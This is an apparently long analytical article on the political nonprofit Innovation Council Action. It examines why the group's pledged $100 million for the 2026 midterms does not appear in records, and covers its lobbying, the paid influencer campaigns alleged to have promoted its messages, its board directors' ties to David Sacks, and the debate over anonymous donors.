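Republicans could have used the help, too. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. A group with a large reserve and a mission to support Trump's allies would have had good reason to spend it in October, when many of them were in trouble.

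The group may have been saving the money for something later, such as the next election or a fight over AI law in the new Congress. Political groups often carry money over, and Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million. But Innovation Council Action had promised to spend its money in 2026, and waiting hurt its main cause, a law to override state AI rules, which became harder to pass once Republicans lost Congress. If the group did keep the money, its 2026 tax return will show a very large year-end balance, but nothing published so far suggests that it did.

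### Did it ever have the money?

There is no public record of the group receiving a large gift, but that alone proves little because such gifts can stay private. The case that the group fell far short of $100 million rests on circumstantial evidence.

The most likely donors were already funding other organisations. Campaign Legal Center calculated in September that a small set of companies and people, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had given more than $180 million to the industry's super PACs and dark money groups for the midterms. That total can include only disclosed gifts, so it does not rule out an undisclosed donation to Innovation Council Action. But the group would have had to persuade these donors to support it as well, or find new ones.

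The group probably found it harder to persuade the AI companies themselves to give money as the year went on. By the autumn, AI companies were calling for the government to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Sacks attacked this as "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would bend the rules in their own favour, and Hashim noted that the group repeated Sacks's arguments. A company that wanted the slowdown would be unlikely to pay for a campaign against it. This dispute came months after the group had missed the primaries, so it can help explain only the later part of the year.

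The group also had something to gain from announcing a large sum before it had the money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes much of the crypto industry's influence in Congress to lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. A lawmaker who believes that $100 million is coming may behave differently before the group spends any of it. The launch coverage also gave potential donors a reason to think the group would matter. This doesn't show that its leaders knew the figure was unrealistic. They may have expected donors to follow Trump's circle, as donors often do, and then found that too few did.

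The main evidence on the other side is that the group survived. It has a director of government affairs, and somebody paid for its events and videos. But an organisation could do all that on a few million dollars a year. Many rich people and companies outside the AI laboratories, from chip makers to data-centre builders, also have an interest in Trump's AI policy, and any of them could have given without leaving a public record.

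If the group fell short, its 2026 tax return will show income well below $100 million, perhaps in the low millions. It will not show whether donors refused, promised money and never sent it, or were waiting for a super PAC that was never set up.

### Did it spend the money out of the FEC's sight?

The promise covered more than campaign ads, and since the summer the group has done some other work, including lobbying, an event and online videos. But it is hard to see how that work could account for $100 million.

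For comparison, Public First Action began a $15 million project to support Republican candidates, with more than $7 million in advertising for conservative lawmakers who favour AI rules, such as Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton. Axios' *AI+ Government* had the story first because the nonprofit shared its announcement. Such groups usually want attention, because an ad that thanks a senator is more useful if the senator, the senator's colleagues and the group's donors all hear about it. To spend $100 million this way, Innovation Council Action would have had to run six or seven projects of that size without reporters, opponents or the lawmakers themselves drawing attention to them.

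Innovation Council Action could have spent large sums quietly on grants to friendly nonprofits, though so far there is no sign of a grant programme. Polling and research can also use up money without much publicity, but rarely this much. This is one of the easier theories to check in 2027, because the tax return will list any grants. The return would show high income and spending if the group had raised the money and spent it quietly, and low figures for both if it had failed to raise it.

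### Did hostility to AI put it off?

By the autumn, AI money had become awkward for the candidates it was supposed to help. A Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cited in September found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. On Election Day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Such votes probably take place where opponents have already organised, so the result overstates opposition in the country as a whole. It is still striking because voters were deciding on actual data centres rather than answering a poll.

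In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her, despite the AI industry's millions. Democrats did well in many states that night, so nobody can say how much the nickname mattered. But the nickname shows how easily an opponent could use the subject against a candidate.

The big AI super PACs had begun to act more cautiously well before then. Leading the Future and Public First put $50.7 million into the primaries, according to Sledge. They spent $21.3 million of that on one New York City race, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI rules and had campaigned on AI safety. By late June, Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies were getting very little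 in return for the millions of dollars they had spent across 35 elections.

After the primaries the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts and industry observers told him that the PACs had realised how much the public had turned against AI. Leading the Future still had money to spend. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described its reserve in July. In October its network still reported $34 million in cash, and it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. That month OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

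The networks' ads also often did not mention AI, according to Koltai, who examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One of Leading the Future's super PACs praised a Democrat in Utah for standing up to MAGA. Another, with money from the same donors, called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

Fear of voters may not explain all of this caution. Industry super PACs often give small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards allies and improves the PACs' record. By White's count, Fairshake, the crypto network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future may have favoured safe seats as much because of this strategy as because of the polls.

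Hostility might explain why Innovation Council Action stayed out of the autumn campaign, if it had money to spend. It explains much less about the spring, because the group launched despite the warning signs. On March 18, eleven days before the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries. In the three months after the launch, the group's competitors spent millions, but no one could find any spending by the group itself.

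Innovation Council Action was also better placed than most AI groups to avoid the subject, because it could have run ads about a Republican's loyalty to Trump without mentioning AI. Nor did the political risk deter every AI group. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million on the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan and $810,000 on the one in Maine. In Kansas it ran an ad that openly promoted AI. All three candidates lost, White reported, which may make donors more careful next time.

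If public hostility was the main obstacle, Innovation Council Action would be expected to have money left over and to have turned to work that voters rarely notice. Its move into lobbying fits this explanation, but its busy social media accounts, which publicly praise AI, count against it.

### Did a truce remove the need for a rival?

Trump's circle had welcomed Innovation Council Action partly out of anger that Leading the Future also supported Democrats. If Trump's circle and Leading the Future had since reconciled, the White House would no longer have needed its own network.

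Leading the Future tried to please Republicans. In April, Fox News reported that the group would spend $1.5 million on three House candidates in safe Republican districts, two of whom had Trump's endorsement. Another Fox News story, republished by the radio station WFMD, said the group planned to spend $2 million on Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. The group's largest spending on a competitive November race also supported a Republican.

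That falls well short of a truce, and no source reports one. Leading the Future kept helping Democrats, which was what had caused the offence. By November, its main committee had given $20 million each to its super PACs for Democratic and Republican races, according to Koltai. The balance across all AI super PACs was worse from the White House's point of view, with White counting $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. Much of the Democratic money went into Democratic primaries, above all the Bores race, so it did not threaten Republican seats. Even so, an official who wanted the industry to fund only Trump's allies had little reason to be satisfied.

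The dates don't fit well either. Innovation Council Action launched even though Leading the Future had already begun trying to win back the White House with its pledge to Byron Donalds in Florida.

A tacit truce is more plausible. Officials may have stopped warning donors away from Leading the Future without ever approving of it. Brockman, his wife, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave that network $125 million, and if they no longer feared the White House's anger, they had less reason to fund a second network. That would have left Innovation Council Action short of donors, and its tax return would look the same as if it had asked for money and failed to get it.

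## What has the group done instead of election spending?

Since the summer of 2026, Innovation Council Action has tried to influence policymakers and conservative opinion online. It sponsored an AI policy event in August, registered a lobbyist in late October, and regularly posts videos of people who oppose AI regulation. The Midas Project, an advocacy group that presses AI companies on safety, has published evidence that someone paid influencers to promote some of those videos, as well as articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action.

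### The Breitbart event

On August 25 the group held an AI policy event with Breitbart News, a right-wing news site that strongly supports Trump. According to Hashim, the group sponsored the event, and the speakers included Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

Breitbart was a sensible partner because its readers tend to support Trump but don't necessarily support the AI industry. Some prominent Republicans, including Josh Hawley, want stricter rules for the industry, and a group that hopes Congress will override state AI laws has to win over that part of the party first.

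Michael's appearance suggests that the administration had not lost interest in the group. Transformer had published its article about the missing election money two months earlier, and a senior official still agreed to speak at an event the group was paying for. This is weak evidence, because Breitbart could probably have attracted an official without the group's help. It is also hard to judge the group's wealth from the event, because policy events usually cost thousands of dollars, or perhaps hundreds of thousands, but not millions.

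### The lobbying registration

In late October Nicholas Elliott, the group's director of government affairs, registered as a federal lobbyist. A registration lists who will lobby, for whom and on what subjects. An organisation that lobbies through its own staff files its own registration, while a lobbying firm files one for each client, as Neil Hill Global Strategies did for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards.

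Federal law generally allows 45 days to register after an employee first lobbies or is hired to lobby. If the group met that deadline, Elliott's work as a lobbyist began in mid-September at the earliest, around the time a public argument broke out over whether to slow AI development. He may have talked to officials before then, since an employee who lobbies only occasionally does not have to register.

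The registration does not show how much the group spends on lobbying, but later reports must. Lobbyists have to file updates four times a year and another report when the work ends, according to ProPublica's lobbying database. The group's first update will cover October to December and is due on January 20, 2027. The standard form, *Lobbying Report* (2026), requires filers to state their income from lobbying or, if they lobby for themselves, their expenses. They must also list the issues they worked on, the lobbyists involved, and the houses of Congress and federal agencies those lobbyists contacted. If Elliott does no lobbying between October and December, the group can tick a box to say so.

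The update will therefore give an official figure for one part of the group's 2026 spending, months before its tax return is due. It will probably not name donors, because the law requires a filer to name another organisation only if that organisation contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and takes an active part in running it.

The lobbying is most likely about a federal law to override state AI rules, the cause the group launched with. Republicans hold both houses of the outgoing Congress, which sits until January 3, so the last weeks of 2026 may be the best chance to pass such a law for some time. But Hashim mentioned only one in-house lobbyist, Elliott, and a single lobbyist costs little by Washington standards.

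### The argument over a slowdown

During the autumn, the group publicly sided with Sacks against the leading AI companies. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to slow AI development. He also asked the government for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that the companies could hold the safety talks needed to coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported him.

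Sacks rejected the idea two days later in a Bloomberg interview, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He said that companies had a basic duty to make their products safe and should not ask for legal exemptions in return. Their request felt to him like bargaining with the government. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that a company releasing unsafe AI could face lawsuits or even criminal charges. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks wanted product liability to discipline the industry instead of a system of government approval. He also asked why the companies needed permission to slow down at all, which *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented as a challenge to their sincerity.

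Any company can slow down by itself, but it would lose ground to its competitors, which is why Amodei wanted them to act together. Liability does not fully address the worry either, because courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Sacks described the industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and two leading companies could well benefit from a slowdown that stopped others from catching up. But Musk's support counts against this argument, since his company competes with both and would be among those held back.

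Sacks also attacked the motives and fears behind the proposal. He suggested that the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had drawn new attention to AI reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

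Trump took the same position. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). The group had used the same word at least five months earlier, on web pages that have since been removed.

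On September 20, Innovation Council Action repeated on X the warning of regulatory capture that Sacks had posted there on the night of September 12. At that point the group, Sacks and the president all agreed. The dates come from the posts' ID numbers, which encode the time of posting.

### The White House changes course

The White House soon became more accommodating. On September 29 Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. In early October Trump announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by the end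 of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

The group and the administration still had much in common. The group describes its purpose as "eliminating red tape", and Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). They may not have disagreed about auditing either. In his September interview, Sacks had called transparency and auditing standards a "good idea", provided that the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

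The group and the White House differed more over how to treat the companies. The group had accused the companies of trying to capture the regulators, and nine days later the president signed an agreement with them. Hashim, writing in November, did not report any position from the group on the agreement. The group exists to promote Trump's agenda, so it could hardly attack the agreement, but praising it so soon after the accusation would have been awkward. The group's known message is closer to the White House's position in mid-September than to its position in October.

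The administration had already moved away from simple deregulation before this. In June Adam Thierer, a technology analyst, saw a "vibe shift" in its AI policy and said its first priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). The same month, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation complained that his improvised crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report summarised in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

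These complaints may also affect the group's fundraising. In March, a donor could assume that promoting Trump's AI agenda meant fewer rules for AI companies. By the summer that was less certain, and some of the group's most likely donors were unhappy with Trump. No donor is on record as refusing to give for this reason.

### The influencer campaigns

The group often posts videos of Sacks, Jensen Huang (the head of the chip maker Nvidia) and other sceptics of AI regulation. Hashim reported that the Midas Project had compiled evidence suggesting that a paid influencer campaign had amplified some of the videos.

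Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication, published a second investigation, by Philip Dowdell, on November 16. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes at least two dozen AI-related campaigns over more than a year. Dowdell concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably received money to promote a series of articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. He believes Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing company, ran the campaigns.

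Dowdell identified them by their links. A click on one of the influencers' shortened links passes through a tracking domain before reaching the article. The tracking address carries a code for the influencer and the campaign, so whoever runs the domain can count the clicks each influencer brings in. Websites often track clicks, but normally the destination site does the counting, and here an intermediary did it. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI, and treated each promoted page as a separate campaign.

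Two pieces of evidence connect the tracking domain to Urban Legend. In 2022 WIRED identified an older domain that the company used, and links from that domain were already passing through the same tracker in 2021. One influencer who used such links confirmed to WIRED that they had a contract with the company. Many tracked links also lead to pages whose addresses name Urban Legend as the source of the visitor, and any address that names another source names Urban Legend too.

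The evidence of payment comes mainly from the company's own terms. In a version from December 2023, the company promises creators fees for "conversions", which can be clicks, sign-ups or donations. An influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links invited followers to become paid influencers and gave them a referral link to Urban Legend.

The tracking codes are better evidence than Model Republic had for some of its earlier allegations. In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston described more than a dozen conservative accounts attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in Congress, within 27 hours. The posts were almost identical, and two contained the same typo. People with similar politics sometimes copy one another without being paid, but that would not normally explain tracking codes. Johnston thought a different firm, Influenceable,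 was probably behind the posts about the bill, so they should not count as evidence about Urban Legend or Innovation Council Action.

The tracking links still do not prove that every influencer made money, because a post that nobody clicks on earns nothing under a pay-per-click system.

Many of the campaigns promoted views that the group shares. The most common themes were attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and too distant from the Trump administration, and support for the administration's position on AI chips and China, including Nvidia's sales there. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. Dowdell also found signs that clients had bought some of the articles. The website Trending Politics, for example, had filed four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored.

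### Who paid?

Dowdell's clearest evidence about a client concerns Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. One of the posts disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI. The connection to Innovation Council Action is less direct and rests partly on campaigns that promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser.

The group is the most obvious suspect for those campaigns, because it had a clear reason to want more readers for its own adviser. But Schachtel's publisher could have paid, as could a company or donor who liked what the articles said. Urban Legend's clients sometimes have conflicting aims, so two campaigns that used it did not necessarily have the same client. The group is also unlikely to have paid for all the AI campaigns, because the earliest date from before mid-November 2025, when it was only beginning to raise money.

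Urban Legend declined to comment, and the websites whose articles it appears to have promoted did not respond to Dowdell. Innovation Council Action did not answer Hashim's request for comment for the November article, which was mainly about the group's directors but mentioned the Midas Project's earlier evidence. The day after Dowdell's investigation appeared, Radauskas (2026) covered it in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, whose summary described the promotion as alleged.

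The Midas Project opposes the group in the debate over AI regulation, which is a reason to read its interpretation with care. But Dowdell published the data behind the investigation, so other people can check the links. He also reported the three cautious articles and the large majority of posts that had nothing to do with AI, though neither helps the case against the industry.

The influencers may not have broken any rules by not disclosing any payments. Lee Fang's *Is Your Favorite Influencer's Opinion Bought and Sold?* argues that no disclosure rules exist for paid political posts of this kind. If the group did pay, the payments are more likely to appear on its tax return than in any FEC filing, because a nonprofit must name its five highest-paid contractors if they received more than $100,000 each. Urban Legend would be listed there if it was one of them.

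Secret influencer campaigns are still a poor explanation for the missing $100 million. If each of the 8,000 posts Dowdell found had cost $1,000, the total would be $8 million, and most of that would have come from clients with no interest in AI.

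## Who directs the group, and who pays for it?

Two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm that David Sacks co-founded in 2017. Mark Woolway is Craft's president, and Brian Murray is a partner and its chief operating officer. Hashim found their names in a recent company filing in Utah and reported them on November 6. The third director, Chris Applegate, appears to be a fundraiser close to Vice President JD Vance. Nobody has publicly identified a donor to the group.

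### The directors

Murray's career has followed Sacks's for years. According to Craft Ventures' *Brian Murray*, he helped start the firm and earlier held leadership roles at the software companies Yammer and Zenefits. Sacks founded Yammer and later ran Zenefits. Murray also has a professional interest in AI policy. He has written about Craft's investments in several AI start-ups, including one that applies AI to manufacturing. Light regulation would probably suit such companies, though some state safety laws apply only to much larger developers.

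Hashim was less certain about Applegate, who seems to be the founder of GrigsbyApplegate, a political consulting and fundraising firm. Vance listed an Applegate on his finance team in 2022, and the New York Times reported in April 2026 that Applegate oversees Vance's relationships with donors. If this is the same man, the group has a director who knows many wealthy Republicans, which would help it raise money. It wouldn't show that Vance has any part in the group.

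In April the group had another director, Charles Gantt, whose filings that month briefly dissolved it. Gantt is the treasurer of MAGA Inc., where he keeps the committee's accounts and signs its reports to the FEC. He is not one of the three people named in the later filing, though he may still be an officer.

The only director known from the spring came from Budowich's old super PAC, while two of the three in the autumn came from Sacks's firm. Transformer did not report who else was on the board in April, so control may have moved toward Sacks's circle in between, or Woolway and Murray may have been there from the start.

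Budowich does not appear on the filing. Macias called him the group's founder in March, and Hashim still described him as its public leader in November. A founder can run a nonprofit as chief executive or as a consultant without a seat on the board, so his absence is not evidence that he has left. But if he has no seat, he has no vote, and the directors could replace him.

### What a seat on the board proves

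A nonprofit's directors govern it by vote. They normally appoint and dismiss its top officers, approve its budget and set its general policy, while the staff handle daily work. Two votes make a majority on a board of three, so unless the group's own rules require more, Woolway and Murray could together decide whether it spends $100 million, and on what. They may rarely use that power, since many boards meet a few times a year and mostly approve what the staff propose.

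A Craft spokesperson told Hashim that the firm "is not a donor or involved in the group" and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The group and the White House did not respond to his questions.

The distinction between the firm and its employees is real. A director owes loyalty to the nonprofit when making decisions for it, whoever pays the director's salary. Directors do not have to give money, and people often join boards because a friend asked them to. Shared memberships also do not reliably show who funds what. The investor Marc Andreessen sits on the presidential advisory council that Sacks co-chairs, yet he is a major donor to the rival group Leading the Future.

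Still, Craft spoke only for the firm and did not say whether Sacks, Woolway or Murray has given the group any of their own money, although no evidence suggests that they have. Craft also did not explain how two of its top executives came to direct a group that Sacks had endorsed. This is unlikely to have been a coincidence. Most likely, Sacks or Budowich wanted board members whom Sacks already trusted.

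The group has repeated Sacks's arguments, but its staff may simply agree with him. Showing that he gives the group instructions would require emails, meeting minutes or a witness's account.

### Sacks's government roles

Trump gave Sacks two jobs in December 2024, as McKenzie (2024) reported for the American Institute of Physics. One was "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, an informal title for an official who coordinates policy on a subject. The other was leading the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts that advises the president.

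As czar, Sacks was a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of work in any 12 months. On March 26, 2026, he told Bloomberg Television that he had used up those days, according to a Reuters report by Bose. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an administration official confirmed his departure. Sacks stayed on as co-chair of the council, alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Trump had appointed the council's first members on March 25, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

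The group launched with Sacks's endorsement three days after he left the czar job. By then he could advise the president but no longer coordinated AI policy in the White House. The change may have mattered little. Sacks had overseen the new White House guidelines on AI, which appeared the week before he stepped down, and he told Bloomberg that he would keep promoting them, as the group also planned to do.

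The connection may go back further, to the summer of 2025, when Sacks and Budowich both worked for the White House and the conversations that led to the group reportedly took place. Budowich left that September, and the group started raising money late in the year. Sacks was still czar then, but there are no reports that he asked anyone for money.

The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy organisation that scrutinises government appointees, argues based on Sacks's financial disclosure that he stands to gain "tremendously" from deregulation. Most technology investors could expect to gain from it too, and Sacks may sincerely think it is good policy. His financial interest is a good reason to ask who funds a group that promotes his policies, but it does not show that he acted improperly.

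### Budowich's record with anonymous money

Budowich has spent much of his career around political money from undisclosed donors. Popular Information reported that he was a senior adviser to Trump's 2020 campaign and chief of staff to Donald Trump Jr. After Trump lost, Budowich directed more than $200,000 to radio and social media ads to build the crowd in Washington on January 6, 2021, the day Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol. The money passed through a nonprofit that did not disclose its donors.

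When the congressional committee investigating the attack sought his bank records, Budowich sued to keep them secret and lost. The money came from Julie Jenkins Fancelli, an heir to the Publix supermarket fortune. Nonprofits can legally withhold donors' names from the public, but not necessarily from Congress.

Budowich later founded MAGA Inc. and two nonprofits, MAGA Action and Securing American Greatness. The latter is the best guide to what he might have hoped to do with Innovation Council Action. It started in March 2024 and raised $275 million that year from fewer than 100 donors, according to Issue One's *Three previously unknown donors gave $26 million to Trump-aligned dark money group*. The largest gift was $35 million, and the average was more than $2.75 million. At that average, about three dozen donors could have supplied the $100 million Innovation Council Action promised.

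By 2026, outsiders had been able to name only four of the donors:

| Donor | Gift | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| American Prosperity Alliance, a pro-Trump nonprofit | $17 million | Tax filings |
| MAGA Action, Budowich's other nonprofit | About $7.7 million | Tax filings |
| Bitcoin Advocacy Project, a nonprofit that promotes cryptocurrency | $2 million | Tax filings |
| Qualcomm, a technology company | $1 million | Its own voluntary disclosure |

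These gifts amount to about a tenth of what Securing American Greatness raised in 2024, and nearly all of that tenth came from two nonprofits that do not have to name their donors. A similar search might eventually find some of Innovation Council Action's donors if they are nonprofits that list their grants on tax returns or companies that choose to report political gifts, but it would not find a rich individual who gave directly.

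Budowich's $100 million figure seems more plausible because he raised far more in 2024 through the same type of legal entity. But donors in 2024 were helping to elect a president, while Innovation Council Action could offer them only influence over one area of policy.

FEC records show that Securing American Greatness gave pro-Trump super PACs over $67 million before the 2024 election, including over $52 million to MAGA Inc. Searches have found no similar records for Innovation Council Action.

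The older nonprofit may have competed with the new one for money, since donors who wanted to support Trump anonymously could already give to it. According to the Brennan Center, it began 2025 with almost $84 million, and it gave MAGA Inc. $21.25 million that year.

### Should the donors be public?

Budowich told Birnbaum that he plans to keep contributors' names private, as other groups do. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors either, as Axios noted when it launched. Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue, yet at least $5.5 million that it passed to super PACs came from undisclosed donors, according to the blog post *The Influence Machine*. Its biggest known donor, Anthropic, announced its own gifts, and any donor to Innovation Council Action could do the same.

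The best argument for donor anonymity is that people who support an unpopular cause may suffer for it. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list, because members identified earlier had lost jobs and faced threats. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. The Court has treated election spending differently. In *Citizens United* (2010), which let companies spend freely on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure requirements for political ads.

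Donors to an AI group could make a similar argument for privacy. Most Americans oppose data centres near their homes, so a company that paid to promote the centres might lose customers or upset its employees. Donors may also fear the government, and the White House official's warning to Leading the Future's donors gave them good reason to want privacy.

That last argument is much weaker for Innovation Council Action, because its donors would be on the administration's side, with little to fear from officials and perhaps something to gain. Anonymity would hide their names from voters, but they could still tell an official privately what they had given. According to the Brennan Center, Meredith O'Rourke, who leads the fundraising for the new White House ballroom, reportedly tells Trump who has donated. No similar report exists about Innovation Council Action, and Sacks may not know who its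 donors are. But if he or anyone else in the administration does know, the secrecy hides the donors only from the public.

Courts have allowed unlimited outside spending on the theory that money cannot corrupt a politician who does not control it. The Brennan Center argues that close ties between politicians and super PACs cast doubt on that theory. The same doubt applies to a nonprofit endorsed by a presidential adviser, because companies with business before the government will take the endorsement as a sign that the administration would welcome their support.

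Disclosure would let people check whether donors had received government favours, but it would not settle whether their donations were the cause. Center for American Progress Action's *How President Trump and His Administration Are Benefiting MAGA Inc. Super PAC* matches donors to that super PAC with contracts, pardons and favourable regulatory decisions they received. The organisation is a partisan opponent of Trump, but readers can judge each case for themselves because MAGA Inc. has to publish its donors' names.

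Privacy matters most for people who give modest sums to causes that officials dislike. A large company has a much weaker claim to privacy when it gives millions to a group that the president's adviser has endorsed. But the law treats both donors alike, so the public will probably learn who paid for Innovation Council Action only if a donor comes forward, another organisation's tax return lists a gift, or an investigator obtains the group's records.
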